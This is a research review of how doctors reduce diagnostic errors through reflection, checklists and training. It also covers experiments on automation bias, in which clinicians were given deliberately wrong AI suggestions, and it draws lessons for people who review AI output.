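The second-year residents showed the pattern expected from availability bias. They did worse on the lookalikes, and gave the diagnosis from the earlier case twice as often as when they had not seen that case. Reflection recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the lookalikes than on the other cases. Reflection improved their scores too, but not by undoing availability bias, since they had shown none.

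The bias may not appear reliably, since Staal and colleagues used the same method and failed to produce it. The improvement after reflection doesn't depend on the bias, but every resident worked quickly first and reflected second, and no group took a second look without the lists, so some of the gain may have come from rereading. In *Think Twice*, an unguided second look raised scores by only 0.02 out of 1. On the same scale, scores here rose by 0.12 for second-year residents and 0.07 for first-years. Rereading therefore probably explains only a small part of the gain, although the doctors and cases were different.

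The same group later found that reading about a disease can mislead residents. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on either Legionnaires' disease or Q fever, and six hours later diagnosed eight cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one. According to Mamede and Schmidt, deliberate reflection brought the lower score back up to normal.

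The scoping review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* mentions an experiment on dengue fever by Li and colleagues in which availability bias led residents to the wrong diagnosis and reflection could not always correct it.

In the earliest of these trials, *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte gave 42 residents in north-eastern Brazil 16 cases, some simple and some complex, without deliberately misleading them. Each resident diagnosed some cases by pattern recognition and others by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference across all the cases together, but it helped with the complex ones. It had no effect on the simple ones, which residents could already diagnose quickly.

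The next trial, *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010), found that conscious thought helped residents but not students on complex cases. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the same data to see which kinds of error had changed. The 34 residents and 50 fourth-year students had each diagnosed four cases quickly and four by reflection. Five experienced internists identified the distracting findings in each case and the wrong diagnoses these might suggest.

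| Diagnosis given | Residents, quick | Residents, reflecting | Students, quick | Students, reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 52% | 24% | 25% |
| Wrong but plausible | 18% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Wrong, matching a distracting finding | 21% | 12% | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong for another reason | 18% | 15% | 30% | 33% |

When they reflected, the residents made 13 more correct diagnoses out of 136, and 13 fewer errors of the kind the distracting findings would suggest. The number of other errors barely changed. This is the best evidence that deliberate reflection can undo premature closure, because the errors that became less frequent were the kind premature closure would be expected to cause. The evidence is still indirect, since the internists identified the distracting findings after the experiment and nobody had compared the same cases with and without those findings.

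The quick condition also hurried the residents, because they had a word puzzle to solve in whatever was left of the eight minutes for each case. This could have exaggerated the benefit of reflection. But in Norman's and Monteiro's experiments, hurried doctors did no worse than careful ones, so haste alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The students gained nothing overall. In their 2022 review, Mamede and Schmidt say that deliberate reflection helped these students with simple cases and harmed them on complex ones. According to the original paper's summary, however, the gain on simple cases came from a third condition, deliberation without attention, in which participants delayed their diagnosis without consciously working on the case.

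### Skin images: better answers, the same overconfidence

A doctor who knew when she was likely to be wrong could use the procedure only in those cases. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reflection improves calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 70% confident on average but right 50% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

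Sixty-one final-year medical students in Brazil looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions with no patient history. They had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis and rate their confidence. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed the visual features for and against their diagnosis, then did the same for two alternatives. The other group searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

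The reflection group's share of correct diagnoses rose from 46.0% to 49.7%, while the puzzle group's fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The effect of reflection was therefore closer to six percentage points than to the eleven that separated the final scores. The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant. The two groups may have started at different levels because the researchers assigned whole teaching groups to the conditions in turn, rather than randomising individual students.

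The students' confidence did not become more realistic. The reflection group was overconfident by 15 points and the puzzle group by 20, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six hardest images, both groups were overconfident by more than 35 points. At the end, students guessed how many images they had got right, and their guesses were not reliably related to their real scores. So people who have just written down the evidence against their own diagnosis may still judge poorly whether it is correct.

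### A trial with no benefit

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students in Dublin to one of three groups. All of them diagnosed four written cases: appendicitis, an amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups filled in a reflection table, which had space for two alternative diagnoses in the short version and six in the long one.

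| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis somewhere in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 47% | Not applicable |
| Short table | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Long table | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The final scores did not differ significantly. The long table took much more work than the short one but was no more effective, partly because students who had to name six alternatives managed three on average. Lambe and colleagues had also worried that struggling to think of alternatives might make students more confident in their first idea, but the students' confidence barely changed.

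In more than a quarter of cases, students wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose a different one. Their difficulty in these cases was in recognising the correct diagnosis, not in naming it, although they had three or more chances to name it and the control group had only one. The knowledge account of diagnostic error predicts this, since weighing the findings for and against each disease requires knowledge of the diseases.

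### Why the trials disagree

Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may reason carefully even when asked for a first impression, so that a reflection table adds little. Expertise did matter in Rotterdam, where residents gained and students didn't on the same cases. But being a student can't be the whole explanation, because the Brazilian students gained with skin images, and Mamede and Schmidt cite a trial by Myung and colleagues, from outside their group, in which fourth-year students improved in a practical examination.

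Case difficulty better explains when reflection helps if it is measured against what the participant knows. Residents in the 2008 trial gained nothing on simple cases, where there were few errors to correct. The students with skin images did not gain reliably on the hardest six, which they got right less than a quarter of the time even after reflecting. Reflection seems to help between these extremes, when people have the knowledge but have not used it. Mamede and Schmidt similarly argue that the difficulty has to be "optimal" for the person. But this can explain almost any result afterwards. Lambe's students got 47% right with no help, and the Rotterdam residents got 43% right when working quickly, so a simple measure of difficulty would not have predicted that only the residents would benefit. Lambe and colleagues point out that their cases, though hard, had no second disease to complicate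 them.

Reflection might also help only when a misleading first impression gives the person something specific to undo. The residents' results fit this, since nearly all their improvement was in errors that matched a distracting finding. Yet the first-year residents in the availability experiment improved without showing the bias, and the Rotterdam students made many errors that matched a distracting finding but reflection hardly reduced them. A misleading finding probably makes reflection more useful only to someone who knows enough to see through it.

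Lambe's students had the vignettes in the same booklet as their tables, so access to the case does not explain the Dublin result. Access may still be necessary for reconsideration to help. *Think Twice* cites a study in which reconsidering a diagnosis helped doctors who could go back to the case but not doctors who couldn't. But in Monteiro's experiment with second looks, reopening the full case made residents no more accurate. Access probably matters only if people have a reason to search the evidence, which the lists provide.

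The trials also differ in who ran them. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that most of the research on deliberate reflection is their own. Myung's group found a benefit, but Ilgen's and Lambe's groups did not, although both departed somewhat from the original instructions. It would help if an independent group repeated the original procedure with residents and included a control group that reread the cases for the same length of time.

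### Time, and right answers changed to wrong ones

On this evidence, the procedure works best for people who know the subject, on cases that are difficult but not beyond them, and when they have all the relevant information. They also need a first answer to examine. Mamede and Schmidt note that the trial cases contained all the information needed for a diagnosis. A doctor in a clinic has to collect that information first, and may never ask the question that would reveal evidence against the first diagnosis.

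People also seem to need a prompt to reflect each time. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, had trainee general practitioners study three worked examples of deliberate reflection and then explain the procedure on video to an imaginary colleague. One to three weeks later, the trainees diagnosed new cases while thinking aloud. They were not told to reflect, and they did not use what they had learned.

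Deliberate reflection takes five to seven minutes a case, which is far too slow for routine use. *Think Twice*, which Mamede co-wrote, acknowledges this. A reviewer would need 17 to 23 hours to apply it to 200 AI outputs. In an editorial on the availability experiment, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time. They argued that doctors would have to use reflection selectively, and that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut had become a harmful bias. Overconfidence makes this even harder to tell. In the skin-image results, students were most overconfident on the images they most often got wrong.

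Selection also matters because reconsidering a correct answer can lead someone to replace it with a wrong one. Lambe's students changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones. (The average scores fell by more than these counts imply, perhaps because some students left the final diagnosis blank.) The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that changing their diagnoses helped them.

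Whether reconsidering improves accuracy depends on how many first answers were right. Suppose a share *p* were right, and people who reconsider correct a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*, so it improves only if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *s*). Lambe's students corrected roughly 13% of their wrong answers and spoiled 19% of their right ones, so reconsidering would have helped only if fewer than about 40% of their first answers had been right. The actual share was 47%, so their accuracy fell.

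The residents who took a second look in Monteiro's experiment corrected about 4% of their wrong answers and spoiled only 1% of their right ones. At those rates, a second look improves accuracy only if initial accuracy is below about 80%, and the residents started well below that. If reviewers had the same rates with an AI system that was right 95% of the time, they would correct about two errors and introduce about nine in 1,000 outputs.

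Real reviewers might do better than this, since they should be less likely to abandon an obviously correct answer than a shaky diagnosis. They also don't have to change the output as soon as they doubt it. A doctor who has listed both cirrhosis and cancer can order a scan before deciding between them. Similarly, a reviewer who can ask for a source or a second opinion is less likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

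## Checklists and training: reminders about bias compared with knowledge of the case

Deliberate reflection takes minutes and helps only doctors who already have the relevant knowledge. A checklist is quicker to use and can supply some of that knowledge. Pilots and surgical teams were already using checklists when Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed several for diagnosis in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011). The diagnostic checklists had not yet been formally tested.

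Researchers have since tested two main kinds of checklist. A debiasing checklist contains questions about the user's reasoning and possible biases, while a content checklist names the features to inspect or the diagnoses to consider. Training can likewise teach doctors about anchoring or about how hepatitis differs from other causes of jaundice. These trials therefore provide direct evidence on the dispute between the bias and knowledge accounts.

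### Sample items

The general checklist by Ely and colleagues includes several questions about the doctor's own thinking. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019) examine a shorter debiasing checklist, TWED, in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*. Its letters stand for threat, "what else?", evidence and dispositional influences, such as tiredness or a crowded ward.

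| Checklist | Kind | Sample items | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General checklist (Ely and colleagues) | Debiasing | "Was I comprehensive?"; "What is the worst-case scenario?" | The alternatives and the evidence |
| TWED (Chew and colleagues) | Debiasing | "What if I am wrong? What else?" | The alternatives and the evidence |
| Heart-tracing checklist | Content | Rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia, intervals | Knowledge of what is abnormal |
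| Diagnosis list for one symptom (Ely and colleagues) | Content | Names of possible causes, with commonly missed ones marked | Knowledge of how to tell them apart |

For the lawyer with abdominal pain, asking "what else?" would prompt his doctor to look for an alternative to recurrent cancer, but wouldn't help her decide where to look. A list of causes might remind her to consider cirrhosis, and a list of features might prompt her to examine the skin of his chest again.

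Ely wrote diagnosis lists for 46 common complaints and used them in his clinic for two years. One patient, a 90-year-old woman with lung disease, heart disease and cancer, was short of breath. Treatment cleared her wheezing, but she still felt breathless. Ely and a resident went through the list for breathlessness, which prompted a blood test for clots, and a scan then showed pulmonary emboli. Ely and colleagues warn against making too much of this case. Many other readings of the lists changed nothing, and many led to further tests that came back negative.

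Eleven doctors and 15 students in Malaysia also used TWED with real patients for three months, as often as they liked, and then discussed it in groups. They found it easy to learn and thought it made them reflect. However, the doctors said they turned to "what else?" and "evidence" when things had not gone as expected. By then they already had a reason to doubt the diagnosis, which a doctor who has settled on one too early usually lacks.

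Two classroom tests of TWED measured accuracy, which Chew and colleagues did not measure in the clinics. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) summarises both tests. In one, which used five case scenarios, people using the checklist scored 18.5 out of 50, against 12.5 for those without it. A similar study with ten scenarios found no improvement, and neither did the SLOW trial.

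### Reading heart tracings

Most of the better trials of content checklists use electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. A reader can check every tracing for the same features, such as the axis (the overall direction in which the signal travels through the heart), the intervals (the times between parts of each beat), and signs of hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) or ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle).

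Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, tracked the eye movements of 16 cardiology residents as they checked their own readings of 12 difficult ECGs. The residents used the six-item checklist in the table above for half of the ECGs and were simply told to check their interpretation for the other half. They had made about 1.5 errors per ECG, and on average they corrected 0.27 of these with the checklist but only 0.04 with the plain instruction.

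The plain instruction had almost no effect, as in the experiments on slowing down. The residents spent 32 seconds checking with the list and 21 without it, so extra time might explain some of the benefit. But with the list they also examined more of the 12 views of the heart that an ECG provides, and made more of the small eye movements that suggest close inspection.

Even so, the checklist corrected fewer than one in five of the errors. (Al-Khafaji and colleagues report 27%, apparently by reading 0.27 errors per tracing as a percentage.) Sibbald's group had also tried a content checklist for examining the heart on a simulator. It helped only when the doctors could re-examine the simulator, not when they went through the items from memory.

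Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, compared the two kinds of checklist directly. They randomly assigned 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows near the end of their specialist training to receive a debiasing checklist, a content checklist or a general instruction to review their answers carefully. Everyone had a lesson on ECGs and practised on six tracings. They then read 20 new ones, each with a short patient history, and checked every interpretation on a separate screen.

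The researchers had chosen ten of the 20 cases to mislead readers. Some came with a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the history, such as a request to rule out atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a patient who only had extra beats. Others showed two important problems, so a reader might stop after finding one. The debiasing group had just learned about both traps, with examples.

Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, and the debiasing checklist did not help even on the misleading tracings. Participants averaged 0.67 errors on an ordinary tracing, 1.08 when the history suggested a wrong diagnosis and 1.82 when the tracing had two problems. The last figure probably exaggerates the effect of bias, because a tracing with two problems has more diagnoses to miss. Expertise made a much larger difference than either checklist. The fellows averaged 0.60 errors per tracing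 and the first-year residents 1.52.

Participants revised only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), the same share as in Monteiro's experiment with second looks. The revised interpretations averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after it.

This result is a problem for both accounts of diagnostic error. Reminders about bias failed on tracings chosen to trigger the biases they described, and the content checklist failed too. Norman, who defends the knowledge account, was one of the researchers, so they probably weren't hoping for the content checklist to fail. Perhaps a list of six features directs attention without adding much knowledge, since a resident who reads "ischaemia" still has to recognise it on the tracing.

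The trial could also have missed a small benefit, because each group had only about 20 people. The eye-tracking experiment could detect small differences more easily because every resident used both methods. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the tracings were easier than in an earlier trial where the same content checklist worked, so there were fewer errors to correct. That could be true of the fellows, but the first-year residents made many errors. They did slightly better with either checklist, though not reliably.

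Using the checklist earlier may not help either. Sibbald and colleagues cite a 1999 ECG experiment in which people who went through the features systematically before forming a diagnosis made more errors.

### Normal tracings

Most checklist experiments use only abnormal cases, so they can't show whether a checklist makes people see problems that aren't there. This matters for reviewers, who may mostly see correct output. A later experiment in Rotterdam included normal tracings. Forty-two first-year general practice residents read nine ECGs without a checklist. Three were normal, three showed atrial fibrillation and three showed ischaemia. A week later, the residents read the same nine ECGs with a randomly assigned debiasing or content checklist, without being told the ECGs were the same. The checklist figures below leave out three residents with very little ECG experience.

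| Measure | No checklist, first week | Content checklist, second week | Debiasing checklist, second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tracings (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy, normal tracings | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Correct management (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Seconds per tracing | 189 | 143 | 144 |

Neither checklist significantly changed the residents' accuracy, confidence or management decisions (whether to reassure the patient, start treatment or refer to a cardiologist), and the two did not differ from each other. The residents showed no sign of raising more false alarms on the normal tracings. They were already cautious, since over 90% of their wrong management decisions on normal and atrial fibrillation tracings were referrals to a cardiologist.

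They did work significantly faster in the second week, but no group reread the tracings without a checklist, so practice alone may explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the small rise in accuracy was also due to practice.

The correlation between the residents' confidence and their accuracy also rose in the second week, from 0.14 to 0.40 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This measure used each resident's averages over all nine tracings, so it shows that more accurate residents tended to be more confident, but not whether residents could tell which of their own answers were wrong.

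### When the right answer is on the list

A list of diagnoses helps more than a list of features because it may include the correct answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin watched a video of each of six simulated patients who were short of breath, chose from 30 tests and gave a diagnosis.

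A control group gave only a final diagnosis. The researchers asked a second group to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students got the same instructions and a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. The list contained the correct diagnosis for three of their six patients, and the researchers had warned them that it might not contain the answer.

| Condition | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
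|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | Not applicable | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt only | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

A list that contained the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points over the control group. When the list omitted it, accuracy was six points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt alone made no reliable difference. Many students given only the prompt wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose another, as Lambe's students did with their reflection tables.

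The list made students about ten points more confident than the control group, whether or not it contained the correct diagnosis, after adjustment for how hard the cases were and whether the student was right. When the correct diagnosis was missing, students also took longer but were no more accurate.

An incomplete list can still improve accuracy on average. If it contains the correct diagnosis in a share *q* of cases, the percentages in the table imply that accuracy changes by 0.26*q* − 0.06(1 − *q*), which is positive once *q* exceeds about 19%. The loss when the correct diagnosis is missing is uncertain and could plausibly be as large as 15 points, but even then the list would raise average accuracy if it contained the answer in about 40% of cases. Patients with unlisted diseases are worse off, and their doctors are also more confident.

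A list of an AI system's known mistakes would involve a similar trade-off. It could help reviewers find the errors on the list, but it might also make them more confident in an output that contains a different error.

Kämmer's experiment did not compare the diagnosis list with a debiasing checklist, but Shimizu and colleagues had done so with medical students in 2013. According to *Content-Specific Checklists*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the diagnosis list improved accuracy compared with intuitive diagnosis, but the debiasing checklist did not. Al-Khafaji and colleagues put the improvement at 60% to 67%. Sibbald and colleagues call it very small and inconsistent, because one group of students improved only on easy cases and another only on difficult ones.

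### Teaching people about bias

A course would be more convenient than a checklist if people remembered and used what it taught. Sherbino, Yip and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, taught cognitive forcing to 56 senior medical students during an emergency medicine placement in Canada. The 90-minute seminar covered two biases: stopping the search after one finding, and choosing a common diagnosis when an uncommon one is correct. Forty-seven students took a test immediately and nine took it two weeks later. The test included cases like those in the seminar and cases of a different type.

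*Poor evidence on whether teaching cognitive debiasing, or cognitive forcing strategies* (Oliver, Oliver and Body, 2017), an evidence summary for emergency doctors, gives these results.

| Response | Tested immediately | Tested after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis, similar cases | 64% | 22% |
| Looked for a second diagnosis, different cases | 55% | 11% |
| Gave the uncommon correct diagnosis, similar cases | 30% | 0% |
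| Gave the uncommon correct diagnosis, different cases | 17% | 11% |

Nine students are too few to measure how fast the lesson's effect faded. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the immediate scores may not reflect any benefit from the lesson. The students also often named a second diagnosis in cases that had only one.

The next trial, reported in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), had a comparison group. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave the seminar to 145 final-year students and left 46 others to study on their own. More than three weeks after the seminar, all of them took a test as part of their end-of-placement examination.

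In cases with two diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained students looked for the second one. In cases where an uncommon diagnosis was correct, 45% of each group found it. In two other cases with only one diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students named a second that didn't exist. None of these differences was significant.

Students in both groups therefore gave a second diagnosis at least as often when there wasn't one as when there was. They were willing to keep searching, but they couldn't tell whether a case had a second diagnosis, and a lesson about stopping too early doesn't teach students how to tell.

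The trial had weaknesses that could have hidden a benefit. The researchers did not randomise the students; the first eight placement groups had the seminar and the next three did not. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, but could easily have missed one of five or ten. One seminar may also be too little. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors might gain more than students, because they rely more on fast thinking. Oliver and colleagues searched for trials of this kind of training in emergency medicine and found only these two, neither of which included qualified doctors.

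### Teaching people to tell diseases apart

Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that training people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The best evidence for these benefits comes from Brazil.

In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues worked with 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight teaching hospitals. They randomly assigned each resident to study cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea for up to two hours. The residents filled in deliberate reflection tables, marked the findings that distinguished one disease from another, and compared their tables with ones completed by experts.

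A week later the researchers tried to induce availability bias, much as in the 2009 Rotterdam experiment. Each resident saw a case of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed three new cases of jaundice and three of diarrhoea. None of the new patients had either disease, but the disease the resident had just seen was a tempting diagnosis for the cases that resembled it.

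| New cases | Resident had studied this group of diseases | Resident had studied the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Resembling the disease just seen | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Not resembling the disease just seen | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Residents who had studied the relevant diseases did equally well whether or not the researchers had tried to bias them. Residents who hadn't studied them scored 0.24 out of 1 on the tempting cases, 0.16 lower than those who had (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the tempting wrong diagnosis in about 20% of those cases, compared with 10% for residents who had studied. On the other cases, the two groups scored 0.41 and 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance.

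The paper's own comparison makes the bias look somewhat stronger than this. It compares the 0.24 with the same residents' score of 0.41 on the other cases, a drop of 0.17. But those residents had studied the diseases in the other cases, so the 0.41 includes any benefit from studying. Compared with the 0.36 scored by residents who had not studied those diseases, the drop is 0.12.

Both groups did the same exercise, and only the diseases differed. The residents resisted the bias only for the diseases they knew better. If they had simply learned to compare alternatives more carefully, they should have resisted it whichever diseases they had studied. The result therefore favours the knowledge account, although it also shows that bias can cause errors when knowledge is weak.

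The benefit may have lasted a week because the residents did not have to remember to use a technique during the test. Kuhn's trainees had to remember one and didn't use it. We can't tell from the Brazilian trial whether the benefit lasts longer than a week or carries over to real patients.

It also can't show that knowledge training works better than bias training, because no group took a course on bias. Sherbino's trials used younger participants, a shorter lesson and, in the larger trial, a longer delay. Two hours of study protected residents against only one trap in one small group of diseases, and they still scored only 0.40. A similar exercise for reviewers would have to pair correct and incorrect outputs from their own field that look alike, and they would probably need a separate exercise for each type of error.

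### Pooled results

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of controlled experiments on tools meant to support doctors' reasoning at work. The initial analysis included 29 studies with 2,732 participants, and results varied widely between studies. An estimated 70% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The estimate fell to 38% when the researchers removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool before the test.

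In the remaining 26 studies, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. Staal and colleagues call this improvement small but clinically important. They looked for factors that predicted a larger benefit and found none, so we can't tell from the pooled result which tools work best or who should use them. An older review, *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, estimated a gain of 0.38 for guided reflection alone, based on studies published between 2000 and 2016.

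Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 25 different diagnostic checklists in 30 articles. Many of the articles described a checklist that nobody had evaluated. Fourteen studies measured the effect on diagnosis, of which seven found an improvement, six did not and one had mixed results. Checklists of specific tasks, such as measuring the intervals on an ECG, succeeded in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for checklists aimed at the doctor's thinking.

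These counts are weaker evidence about bias than they seem. Some studies appear in both categories, and the checklists aimed at thinking include lists of diagnoses as well as questions about bias. Four of the five successes for task checklists come from Sibbald's group. The fifth is a trial by Kok and colleagues in which medical students found 50% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist and 42% without one.

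Four of five studies that compared the same people before and after using a checklist found an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. Some of the before-and-after gains may therefore come from practice or from taking a second look.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examined 54 randomised trials of debiasing training with students, not limited to medicine. The training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations (0.14 to 0.39), slightly more than the gain from Staal's diagnostic tools, but the improvement was on tasks that target a particular bias, not in diagnostic accuracy. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, there were some signs that negative results had gone unpublished, and it is uncertain whether the skills transfer outside the classroom.

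The other review, *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, covers 50 studies from 2014 to 2024, 46 of which reported an improvement. That high success rate is hard to reconcile with the trials above. Many of the courses taught medicine and reasoning together, such as a class that combined clinical reasoning with the physiology of breathing, so their results don't show that teaching about bias works.

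### Real patients and experienced doctors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test cases and from students or doctors in training. AHRQ gives several reasons why such experiments may overestimate the benefit of checklists. The experiments often use complex cases, which leave more errors to correct than ordinary practice does. Participants are less experienced than most practising doctors, and some studies have found that novices benefit more from checklists. Participants also have to use the checklist on every case, while doctors at work may use it inconsistently.

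*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a review that looked for results from clinical settings, found four studies of checklists. Two are Sibbald's cardiology studies, which AHRQ classes as experimental. In the third, Mark Graber and colleagues used checklists in emergency departments and concluded that the checklists could prevent errors by suggesting additional diagnoses, if doctors used them consistently. In the fourth, diagnosis was no more accurate with a symptom checklist than with usual care.

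Only one of the checklist trials in AHRQ's table was done in clinical work. In that 2015 trial, Ely and Graber tested the diagnosis lists, which one of them had invented, with primary care physicians. They found no significant difference overall between doctors who used the lists and doctors who didn't, although the lists had led to the diagnosis of the 90-year-old woman's pulmonary emboli.

Pan and colleagues' study of abdominal pain had a better result. Diagnoses were correct in about 95% of cases with a checklist, compared with 82% and 86% in two subgroups without one. But Pan's team compared past records instead of assigning the checklist at random, so the patients or doctors may have differed in other ways.

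*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports the most striking result from practice, a 77% fall in diagnostic errors in a programme where neurosurgeons provided continuing education to primary care physicians, who also used a standard questionnaire. The training was ongoing and covered particular conditions, unlike Sherbino's single seminar on bias, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the questionnaire.

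## How doctors respond to wrong AI suggestions

In most of the trials so far, the misleading idea came from the doctor's own memory or from a finding in the case, whereas a reviewer of AI usually gets it from the AI. Several research groups have tested how often wrong AI suggestions change doctors' judgements, and their headline figures range from about 7% of judgements to most of them. Much of this spread arises because the researchers counted different things, though doctors also behave differently in different tasks.

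### Mammograms and brain scans

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

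More experienced radiologists rated more mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced radiologists 82.3% and 45.5%.

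These numbers compare ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any gain from right ones. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the harm can't be measured separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

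In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless quirk of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the lack of any effect on the very experienced readers may be luck, but the inexperienced readers clearly did worse with the AI than without it.

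In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. This fits the finding that emergency doctors tested less often for blood clots after a triage nurse had mentioned heart failure.

### Physicians with AI training

If wrong advice misleads people because they don't know that AI systems make mistakes, then teaching them this should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers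 put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) includes a vignette about a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered AI suggestion was ALS, a fatal degeneration of the nerve cells that control movement, and it cited an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the vignette. A physician who compared the AI's evidence with the vignette could have caught the error.

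Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians whose suggestions were all unaltered averaged 84.9%, and the first diagnosis they listed was correct in 90.5% of cases. For those with three altered suggestions, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%.

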